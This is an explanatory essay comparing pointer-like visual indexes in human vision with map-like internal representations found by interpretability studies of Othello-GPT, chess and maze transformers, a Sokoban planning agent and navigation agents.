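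In support of this, they found that showing people in advance where the items would appear had little effect on small sets but did affect the counting of larger ones, and that the spacing of the items mattered only for larger sets. Subitizing also failed when vision could not separate the items automatically, so people could subitize squares arranged side by side but not the same squares nested inside each other. Lack of time does not seem to cause the limit, because Simon and Vaishnavi found that it remained when people could inspect the items in an afterimage for as long as they liked. These results are good evidence that vision separates objects before anyone counts them, but weaker evidence that it does so with the same pointers that people use for tracking.

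Jacquie Burkell and Pylyshyn tested whether people can search among a few indexed objects as if the others were not there. The screen showed 11 black Xs, and a second later three to five more appeared, which should have attracted the indexes. After another 100 milliseconds, each X lost one of its two bars and the other bar turned red or green. Participants then looked for one combination of color and tilt, such as a green line leaning to the left.

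The whole screen contained other green lines and other lines leaning to the left, so participants had to check both features. This kind of search takes about 40 to 60 milliseconds per line. Among the late arrivals, a single feature was sometimes enough to identify the target. Participants then showed the faster pattern of a single-feature search, which typically takes 10 to 15 milliseconds per line. The kind of search needed depends on the set of lines being searched, so participants must have been treating the late arrivals as the whole set.

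The search took no longer when the late-appearing items were further apart. A spotlight that had to cross the space between them would have taken longer, so in this respect people behave as if they had pointers. Watson and Humphreys obtained very similar results but concluded that people suppress the old items instead of selecting the new ones. Pylyshyn accepts that indexes might work by suppression, provided that they give direct access to the selected objects. The experiment therefore supports direct access but does not show how the brain provides it.

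### Mental images without an inner map

Many people experience mental images as pictures, and the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that the mind lays them out on something like a two-dimensional display, which would be a dense map. In his best-known experiment, participants imagined a map they had memorised and shifted their attention from one place on it to another. The time they needed increased linearly with the distance between the two places.

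A display explains this easily because attention has to cross the space in between, whereas a list gives equally quick access to every entry. A display also explains how people can discover relations they never stored, such as one town lying on a straight line between two others. Kosslyn argued that a display is already needed to explain why the world looks stable in ordinary vision while the eyes jump around. If he is right, the same mechanism accounts for all of these facts, with nothing extra needed for imagery.

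Pylyshyn replied that the scene in front of the viewer can supply the geometry. Suppose someone looking at a wall imagines three towns, A, B and C, on a straight road, and attaches each to one of three marks that lie in a line. When the person's attention moves from A to C, it passes B because the marks on the wall are in line, so nothing inside the head has to be straight. Martha Farah had found that people detect a flash of light more easily if it falls on a figure they are imagining on a grid. She got the same result when she just asked people to attend to the relevant parts of the grid, so the effect need not mean that people project an inner picture onto it.

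This explanation only works when people have something to look at. When they don't, Pylyshyn relies on their knowledge of the world. Someone who imagines looking across a map knows that longer distances take longer to cross, and so lets more time pass. He reports that the effect of distance disappeared when he stopped asking participants to imagine scanning a real display, which is a problem for any theory in which attention has to cross a mental display. Kosslyn's side could answer that people need not scan such a display continuously, just as their eyes can jump across a page. Both positions would then fit people who scan and people who don't, so response times alone could not decide between them.

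Indexes imply a limit that a display does not. A viewer with four or five indexes can attach only four or five parts of an image to the scene at once, although Pylyshyn allows that a single part may be a whole row or column of a grid. Indexes also help little with imagined movement, because the marks on the wall stay still. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that people can keep as many objects moving in their imagination as they can track on a screen.

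The evidence on the stability of vision favours Pylyshyn. David Irwin found that people retain the positions of at most three or four objects from one glance to the next, which is close to the proposed number of indexes and far too few for a panoramic picture. It is less certain that indexes survive an eye movement. The eye can sweep an object's image across the retina at about 800 degrees per second, while the fastest reported movement of attention is 250 degrees per second. But Pylyshyn later noted informally that people track objects equally well when they are free to move their eyes.

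One can reject the inner display and still argue that vision uses a map at an earlier stage. Early vision takes in the whole visual field, and Pylyshyn's own network starts from a map of it. On this view, the map is the basic record of space and indexes are a way of reading it. Pylyshyn suggested in 2001 that vision may instead detect objects first and then determine their locations, as it determines their colours. The tracking experiments support this to the extent that people can follow an object whose location keeps changing, but his network cannot select an object without the map.

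### A fixed number or a shared resource

The students' accuracy dropped as targets were added, even below the limit of four or five. If people had a fixed set of four or five indexes, they should track any number of targets up to that limit about equally well. The main alternative is that people divide a resource among as many targets as they like, with less for each. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) argued for a resource-limited mechanism of this kind in *How many objects can you track?*, in which the number of trackers can vary.

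Measurements by Holcombe and Chen support the same conclusion. People can follow one object among others on the same path only if no more than about seven objects per second pass a given point. With three targets, this limit falls below three per second. If each target had its own independent slot, the limit should have stayed the same. A shared resource, or a single tracker that divides its time, would explain the drop, because each target would get only about a third of the resource or time.

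There may also be no limit on the number of targets as such. In one proposal, the brain marks each target with a peak of activity on a map of the visual field and suppresses the activity around it, so targets interfere with each other only when they come close. People would then do worse with more targets because of crowding, and tracking would need a map but no separate list of pointers. *Attending to Moving Objects* (Holcombe, 2023) argues instead that tracking is limited by a finite resource, not by competition for space. Decades of experiments have not settled the question, but Holcombe finds no clear evidence for slots.

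The limit also depends on where the targets are. Each half of the visual field projects to the opposite hemisphere of the brain. Alvarez and Cavanagh found in 2005 that people who were tracking targets in the left half could also track targets in the right half with little or no loss of accuracy. According to Holcombe, three studies estimated that the two hemispheres are at least 90% independent. A single pool of indexes cannot explain this, because every index in use on the left would be unavailable on the right. Pylyshyn could have replaced it with two smaller pools, but the brain would then need a way to transfer an object from one pool to the other when it crosses the middle.

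Searches among stationary objects show the same division. Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh marked in advance the locations that might contain the target and left many distractors on the screen. People did much better when the marked locations were split between the two halves of the visual field. This advantage disappeared when colour marked the relevant objects instead. Pylyshyn may therefore have been right that tracking and searching a subset depend on the same mechanism, even if he was wrong about its capacity.

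### Trackers without labels

Pylyshyn's theory also requires indexes that the mind can tell apart. A cup inside a box is different from a box inside a cup, so someone evaluating INSIDE(x, y) must know which index is x and which is y. A programmer can tell computer pointers apart by reserving pointer A for the first item and pointer B for the second, but people apparently can't tell their mental trackers apart in this way. Participants who try to remember the identities of several moving targets soon lose track of which is which, even though they still know which objects are targets.

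Holcombe compares people's mental trackers to a set in the programming language Python. A program can add an item to a set and check whether the set contains it, but the items have no order. Pylyshyn suggested that the brain may need to keep trackers distinct in order to connect each target's new position with its previous one. Holcombe answers that any such distinction does not give people explicit knowledge of which target is which. The discoverers of position IDs in vision-language models liken a network's pointers to visual indexes. Anyone who makes this comparison has to specify whether they mean the labelled indexes of Pylyshyn's theory or the unlabelled trackers that people seem to have.

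People also learn surprisingly little about the features of what they track. Saiki and Holcombe showed participants a large field of dots. Participants easily noticed one dot changing colour when the dots stood still, but were blind to such changes when all the dots moved. Holcombe does not conclude that tracking is completely blind to features. People can also focus their attention on a single target and update what they know about it, and experiments have trouble separating this ability from tracking.

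Recordings of brain activity are consistent with a tracker that stores no features. A talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* session concerned the CDA, an electrical signal used to study visual working memory. Participants tracked moving discs and, in one condition, also had to remember the colours on them. The signal's strength depended almost entirely on how many discs they tracked, and the number of colours per disc made no reliable difference. The researchers concluded that the signal largely reflects pointers to the discs, but it would look the same whether or not the pointers had labels. Memory for features also seems to be less divided between the two halves of the visual field than tracking is, since spreading items across both halves helps people remember them only slightly.

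People seem to judge how two coloured objects are arranged by attending to one object at a time. Holcombe, Linares and Pashkam showed participants two concentric rings of moving coloured discs and asked which colour in the outer ring was lined up with a given colour in the inner ring. When the discs moved fast enough to cause mistakes, participants most often named the disc just behind the correct one, as if the correct disc had moved on before their attention arrived. At speeds too high for tracking, they could still see the colours but could not tell which ones were aligned.

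## Transformers trained on board games and mazes

The networks in this section receive a game or a maze as a list of symbols, whereas people see a scene before they attach indexes to the objects in it. An image of a maze would already give the networks a grid, but without one they can have a map only if they learn to build it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained Othello-GPT, the best-known of these transformers, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board.

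Othello-GPT received each game as a sequence of up to 60 tokens, each representing the square played in one move. The tokens don't include the colours of the discs or indicate that squares such as B4 and C4 are neighbours. The network had eight layers and learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time.

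A separate probe for each of the 64 squares tested whether the network kept track of the board. Each probe used the network's activation at the latest move to predict whether its square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on the random network, so most of the information must have come from training.

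Li and colleagues then edited the squares. They changed an activation x in small steps until the probe reported a different colour for one square:

x' = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures the gap between the probe's report and the desired board, and α is the size of the step. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, because otherwise the later layers could still read the old board.

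If a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square. If an edit turns the white disc black, the row no longer allows that move. The network's predictions followed the edited board. The edits reduced the average difference between the predictions and the edited board's legal moves from 2.68 squares to 0.12, counting both missing and extra moves. They worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

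### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network's code for the board was linear if each square was labelled relative to the current player. Li and colleagues had concluded that it was nonlinear.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
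| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Black's discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. A linear probe can't multiply, so it can't compute the colour even if it can read both m and t perfectly. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels, and even a one-layer network had a linear code for the board.

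The linear code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a given square to the activation at each layer. Changing the owner of a disc this way reduced the average difference between the model's predictions and the legal moves of the edited board from 2.72 squares to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Researchers have since studied chess, where pieces move and an occupied square can become empty again. Adam Karvonen (2024) applied linear probes to a network trained on records of chess games and found a structured representation of the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) instead trains networks to output the complete state of the game after every move. A board representation in such a network would not be emergent by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because the task requires one.

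### One board or many local rules

A conventional Othello program keeps one board and updates it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to compute what is on each square from the whole list of moves in a few steps, perhaps with a large number of local rules. One such rule might be that if the player has just moved to D3, E3 held an opposing disc and F3 held one of the player's own, then the disc on E3 flips to the player's color.

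The online post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network relies on many heuristic rules. One commenter replied that such rules may be close to the best solution this architecture allows. The rules are also compatible with a map, since a rule that determines who owns E3 fills in one cell, and the edits show that later layers use the result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for rules in individual neurons, but still describes a network that first updates a board and then predicts legal moves from it.

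Local rules would count more strongly against a dense map if their results did not add up to one consistent board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed two tests of this consistency in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They argue that legal predictions alone are weak evidence of a consistent board. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A player can add a disc to any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any record of the board.

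Their compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on random games. A second version, which Li and colleagues trained on human championship games, did poorly on both. It usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. It also failed immediately when Vafa and colleagues forced the games onto unexpected paths, while the first version's predictions stayed nearly perfect.

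The networks that give directions in Manhattan show the same pattern. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression and recognised only 20% of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on compression and recognised nearly all of these continuations. When random legal turns replaced 10% of the networks' choices, the shortest-route network completed 8% of its trips and the random-walk network completed nearly all. Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi in a network trained on random walks, so their success is weak evidence about networks that learn from efficient routes.

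The compression test counts a pair of sequences as a failure if the network gives even one continuation a probability above the threshold after one sequence but not after the other, so a network with a correct map and a little noise could fail. To check this for Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The street map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map they reconstructed from the network's routes, so noise alone doesn't explain the network's mistakes.

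### Enough of the board to find the legal moves

A network might also store only the parts of the board that affect the next move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this in how networks learn new tasks. They gave every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained networks on a small set of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position.

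On this measure, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one that had learned nothing beforehand scored 0.708. On the measure of how well they distinguished different positions, the Othello transformer scored 0.624 and the other scored 0.843. Learning Othello apparently did not make the transformer any more likely to rely on the board in a new task.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group positions by their legal moves. The networks gave more similar answers for two different positions if both allowed the same moves. In another experiment, they trained a network with a different architecture, Mamba, to output the board itself. Even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

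Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the idea that language models trained on Othello learn to represent the board. They trained seven models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned very similar features. These results strengthen the evidence that networks represent the board, but they don't show that networks rely on that representation when they learn something new.

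The edits test whether the network uses its board to predict moves, while the random labels test whether it generalises from the board in another task. Othello-GPT also stores other information, such as which discs the last move flipped, and this can differ between two games that reach the same position. Training on a new task could make the network rely on these differences even if its board is accurate. Predicting random labels is also an unusual task, because changing the owner of a single disc can change the correct answer.

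Othello-GPT may not always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common towards the end of the game, when a simpler rule may be enough because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But editing the network's internal board still worked in this half of the game, reducing the average error from 1.99 squares to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suspect the network has more than one way of reaching its predictions.

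*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also found errors in chess networks. For each network, it started games from 1,000 ten-move openings and used adversaries to steer them towards positions where the network would choose an illegal move. Against most of the networks, at least one adversary succeeded nearly every time. In ordinary tests, even the networks trained on the smaller datasets chose legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time. The study concludes that the networks' implicit world models "are not sound". But one wrong square can make an illegal move look legal, so a network with a slightly inaccurate board would also fail this test.

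I would not expect the dispute to end with a simple yes or no.

### Othello-GPT and the five tests

Othello-GPT passes the empty-space test in the sense that "empty" has its own direction for each playable square, and adding this direction changes the predicted moves. But emptiness is the easiest part of the board to compute. A square is empty until its token appears in the move list and full afterwards, so a linear function can compute this from the input, as Li and colleagues note. By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the network has therefore learned who owns each disc but not which squares are empty.

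Nanda and colleagues traced how the network represents empty squares. When a move appears in the list, attention heads in the first layer (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel) copy it to the tokens that follow. The vector these heads write points nearly opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 is exactly opposite). Immediately after this step, a probe distinguished empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. In effect, the network marks each square that a player has used and leaves empty squares unmarked. This is still a dense map, like a grid that stores 0 for each empty square.

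The single-entry edit is less decisive, because a network that stored a list of discs, with entries such as "D3, mine", could have produced the same results. Li and colleagues only changed the owners of discs, which would alter one entry in the list. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs, which would delete an entry. Discs never move in Othello, so an entry for the disc on D3 and a cell for square D3 always contain the same information, and the test of identity in motion has no equivalent.

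The number of objects stored is better evidence for a map. An Othello board fills up from 4 discs to as many as 64, and a linear probe can read nearly all of them from a single activation of 512 numbers. A system with four or five pointers couldn't store that many. The probe's accuracy falls near the end of the game, but the network may not need the full board by then.

A map is also more compact than a list for most of the game. Storing one of three states for each of 64 squares takes 64 × log2(3) ≈ 101 bits. A list needs 7 bits per disc, six for the square and one for the owner, so it is larger than the map once the board has 15 discs, after eleven moves. The input format also favours a map, because each playable square has its own token.

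### Reading a maze from one token

A maze consists only of cells and the openings between them, so it has no objects to point to. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists, in random order, every pair of neighbouring cells with an opening between them, then gives the starting cell and the target. After a token that marks the start of the path, the network has to produce the shortest route cell by cell. Their best network gave the exact shortest route for 82.4% of new 6 by 6 mazes. It reached the target in 99.2%, but some of those routes went through walls.

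Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether there was a wall on each side of every cell. All the probes read the same activation, taken at the token that marks the start of the path. This token comes after the whole description of the maze, so attention can bring information about every opening to that position. In the best network, the probes were more than 90% accurate at an early layer. Part of this accuracy requires no information about the particular maze, because 24 of the 144 cell sides in a 6 by 6 maze belong to the outer wall, which is always there.

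The paper did not establish that the network used this information. The probes' accuracy improved most at the same stages of training as the network's ability to solve mazes, which the paper describes as "suggestive but incomplete evidence" of a causal role. Some networks also solved mazes fairly well even though linear probes could not decode the walls.

### Features for single connections

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that earlier attempts to edit mazes along the directions of linear probes had struggled. They took a different approach with two new networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. The two differ mainly in how they encode a token's place in the list. Stan learned a separate vector for each place, and can't handle lists longer than those it saw in training. Terry uses rotary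 encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's place. Networks of this type coped better with longer lists.

Each connection in the list takes up four tokens: a cell, a connecting symbol, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. Spies and colleagues found that at each semicolon, several attention heads in the first layer attended to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, one of these heads in Stan mostly attended to the light cells and another to the dark ones. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so together the heads collect both cells of every connection.

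To find out what the semicolons contained after this step, Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A network can store more features than its activations have dimensions if the features' directions overlap, but then a single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It converts an activation x into a longer vector f, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from f. In the usual form,

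f = g(Ax + a) and x̂ = Bf + b,

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Each column of B is the direction of one feature. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder doesn't need labels, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what the network stores. After training, they have to work out what each feature means.

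Stan's and Terry's activations have 512 dimensions, and the autoencoders converted them into 2,048 features, of which only about 20 to 30 were active at a time. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions left the networks' behaviour unchanged, so the features had captured the information that behaviour depended on. Spies and colleagues trained decision trees to identify the connection just before a semicolon from the features at that semicolon. In Terry, a single feature was enough to identify each connection. Stan combined a feature specific to the connection with a general one for semicolons. An edit along a linear probe's direction would disturb both features, which may explain why the earlier edits failed.

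### Adding and removing openings

Spies and colleagues opened a wall by raising the feature for the missing connection to the highest value they had seen it take in a small sample, and closed an opening by setting its feature to zero. In one example, they switched on the feature for an opening between cells (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry's path changed to fit the edited maze, which is causal evidence that the probes could not provide.

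Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. In Stan, 35% of the additions succeeded and all the removals failed, but the failures don't reveal much about its features because each removal test used a maze with an extra connection, which made the list too long for Stan to handle even before the edit. Terry doesn't have this problem, and Spies and colleagues describe additions as consistently more effective overall. They suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

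Copies of the information could also explain the difference. After a connection is removed, the tokens for its two cells are still in the list, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from them. Nothing in the list contradicts an added connection, because the list includes only openings, not walls.

Stan failed when a longer list described an extra connection, but it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added directly to its activations. Its limit therefore seems to come from how it processes the list, not from how many connections it can represent.

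### A map, a list or a graph

The empty-space test gives a different result for mazes than for Othello. Stan and Terry have no feature for a wall, and a side is closed if its connection never appears. Ivanitskiy and colleagues could read every wall from one activation in their network, at the start-of-path token. But that activation could be just a sum of list entries, one for each opening, which a linear probe can read as a complete map. An edit to the activation that closed one opening and changed the route would be better evidence of a map.

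In the single-entry edit, switching on one feature opens one wall. This could change a cell in a map of openings or add an entry to a list, but the way Spies and colleagues made the edit suggests a list. A missing connection has no semicolon of its own, so they switched on its feature at every semicolon, and the network could still use the connection. In a list that arrives in random order, later layers have to find a connection by its content, wherever it is stored.

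However, each feature specifies which two cells are connected and leaves nothing further to look up, so these entries are not object pointers. Together, the features form a graph, like the topological maps that some robots use. The task requires only a graph, because at each step the network has to determine which cells it can reach from the current one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an attention head in one of their networks that attended mostly to these cells.

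A graph of openings doesn't record that two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close together. The networks do seem to learn some of this geometry, but they store it in their weights, in the vectors they learn for the cells' tokens. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that these vectors are more similar for cells that are close together on the grid, at least over short distances. The vectors are the same for every maze, while each maze's layout is stored in the activations as a set of connections.

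## Agents that plan and navigate

A maze transformer has to build any map it uses from a list of symbols, but other networks have a grid in every layer. A layer of a convolutional network consists of several grids called channels, each with one number per location. With 32 channels and an 8 by 8 board, the layer keeps a vector h of 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In the simplest case, it updates a square by combining the vectors at that square and its eight neighbours:

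h'(x, y) = g(Σ K(i, j) h(x + i, y + j)),

where i and j run from −1 to 1 and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights K, called a kernel, are the same everywhere on the board.

These networks have an entry for every location before training starts, so the open questions are what the entries contain after training and whether the network relies on the ones for empty squares.

### A plan laid out on the board

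In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled space. The player can't pull a box, so one push into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that plays the game well. It has three convolutional layers that carry activations over from one move to the next, and it makes three passes through all three layers, called ticks, before each move. The agent learns only from rewards and has no simulator in which to try out moves.

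Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model-free agent plans. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only the 32 numbers the network stored at that square, and it did far better than a probe given the same square of the raw input. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped the network probes, though it helped the raw-input probes considerably. The network therefore stores its plan for a square at that square.

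The agent forms its plan over several ticks. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks. In individual levels, the planned route grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The agent sometimes dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent in that paper also walked in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute.

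To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares along the short route, and a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
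|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are a noisy control. Their success rates on the agent's route had a standard deviation of more than 30 points, so some must have worked quite well. The probe vectors worked much more consistently.

These edits changed the entries for empty floor, which a list of boxes would not include. But each edit also changed the square where the long route began, so the success rates don't show how much the empty squares contributed.

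### How the plan spreads and where it stops

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of this agent, a DRC network, and could read its plan directly from many of them, with little need for probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. They counted 20 channels for box movement, 10 for agent movement and 29 that combined several directions.

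Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for edits along a probe's directions. For channels representing the agent's own movement, edits worked in 53.2% of cases, against 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

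The kernels extend the plan step by step. Suppose the "box right" channel has the values (1,0,0,0,0) along a row with a box in the first square. A kernel that keeps each value and copies it one square to the right gives (1,1,0,0,0) after one step and (1,1,1,0,0) after two. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the targets, and weaker ones pass a route from one direction's channel to another's, so that it turns a corner. If two directions are active at the same square, each reduces the other's activation until the stronger one dominates.

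Obstacles stop this growth by adding negative values. When a route runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, which lets an alternative route replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where the agent normally backs out of a dead end. When they made the values at the wall positive, the agent planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, the same edit kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next few moves.

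The agent plans with values stored at squares that contain no box, and changing those values changes where it treats pushing a box as possible. This is the clearest evidence that it uses a map. Unlike the maze transformers, which store openings and leave out walls, these channels mark obstacles and let a plan spread across any unmarked square. The agent therefore depends on free space, which is represented by the absence of an obstacle.

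Distance matters too, as the map account predicts. A kernel moves information only one square at a time, so longer routes take more steps to form. On large boards, the plan faded after about 10 to 15 squares. The agent, trained on 10 by 10 boards, solved a 20 by 20 version of one level but failed on 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve the 40 by 40 version. But the size of the kernels imposes the effect of distance, so the effect is little evidence of what the agent learned.

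A grid-shaped channel is not always a map. Four of the channels copy the agent's next move to every square of the board, so their values at a square contain no information about that square. Yet edits to these channels worked 99.7% of the time, more often than edits to any others. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that many channels were shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and had to correct for the shift before they could interpret them.

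The plan doesn't seem to be organised by box. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, so the channels separate the pushes by time. No known channel belongs to a particular box. However, 21 channels remain unexplained, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't yet know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. A pointer to the current box could be involved.

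The network had to learn everything except the grid and the reach of its kernels. It had no kernels that made directions compete during the first 10 million of its 2 billion training steps, but they were in place by about 19 million. Four other separately trained networks developed similar channels and kernels, but all of them had the same architecture, so a transformer trained on Sokoban might represent its plan differently.

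### One active spot in a maze

In an older experiment, described in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a convolutional network that keeps track of a single object. Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

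A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells. The mazes measure up to 25 by 25 squares, so each cell covers about 2.4 squares. In 11 of the channels, the cells at the cheese's location were active. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes, then checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

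The 11% figure also indicates that the cheese channels carry little information about where the walls and free space are. The other maze had different walls, so if these channels had carried much of that information, the patch should have disrupted the network's route more often. The network finds its way through new mazes, so it must register walls somewhere, but mostly outside these channels.

Mini and colleagues then changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They chose a cell in one cheese channel and set it to +5.5, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and calculated

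(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves that lead directly to the target. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all eleven. If a ten-step route scores 0.647, the network has only about a 1.3% chance of following it without a single wrong move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

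A single active spot in these channels resembles a pointer in that it picks out one object on the grid, and Pylyshyn's network model similarly attaches an index by selecting the most active point on a map. Unlike an index, however, the spot already identifies the object as cheese, so there is nothing further to look up. The network also recomputes the spot from each new image, so if two identical pieces of cheese moved around, nothing would keep the spot attached to one of them.

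The edit itself is evidence for a map. When the real cheese was still in the maze, activating a new cell left the cheese's own spot active, so the channel had two active spots at once. A pointer that stores one address couldn't represent both. The network usually favoured the new spot, which suggests that later layers compare how active the cells are. If those layers select only the strongest spot, they would work much like a pointer, but the experiment doesn't isolate that step.

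### Finding the way without sight

Networks with no built-in grid have a map only if they learn one. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera. At each step, they received their position, their heading and the goal's position, all relative to where they had started. They could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and failing. Their memory was the state of a recurrent network, which consisted of 3,072 numbers with no spatial arrangement.

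The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, often by following walls. Their path efficiency was 62.9%. This measure divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route and counts a failure as zero. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

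Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan of the walkable areas from an agent's final memory. They scored it by intersection over union, the area that the drawn and true plans share divided by the total area the two cover together. The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that had followed the same path, so training added information about the layout.

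But the decoder was a complex nonlinear network that had learned what houses are usually like. If an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder mapped only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, so it could perhaps have drawn much of the plan from a list of places where the agent had walked or bumped into something. The result shows that the memory contains information about free space, but not that it has an entry for every location.

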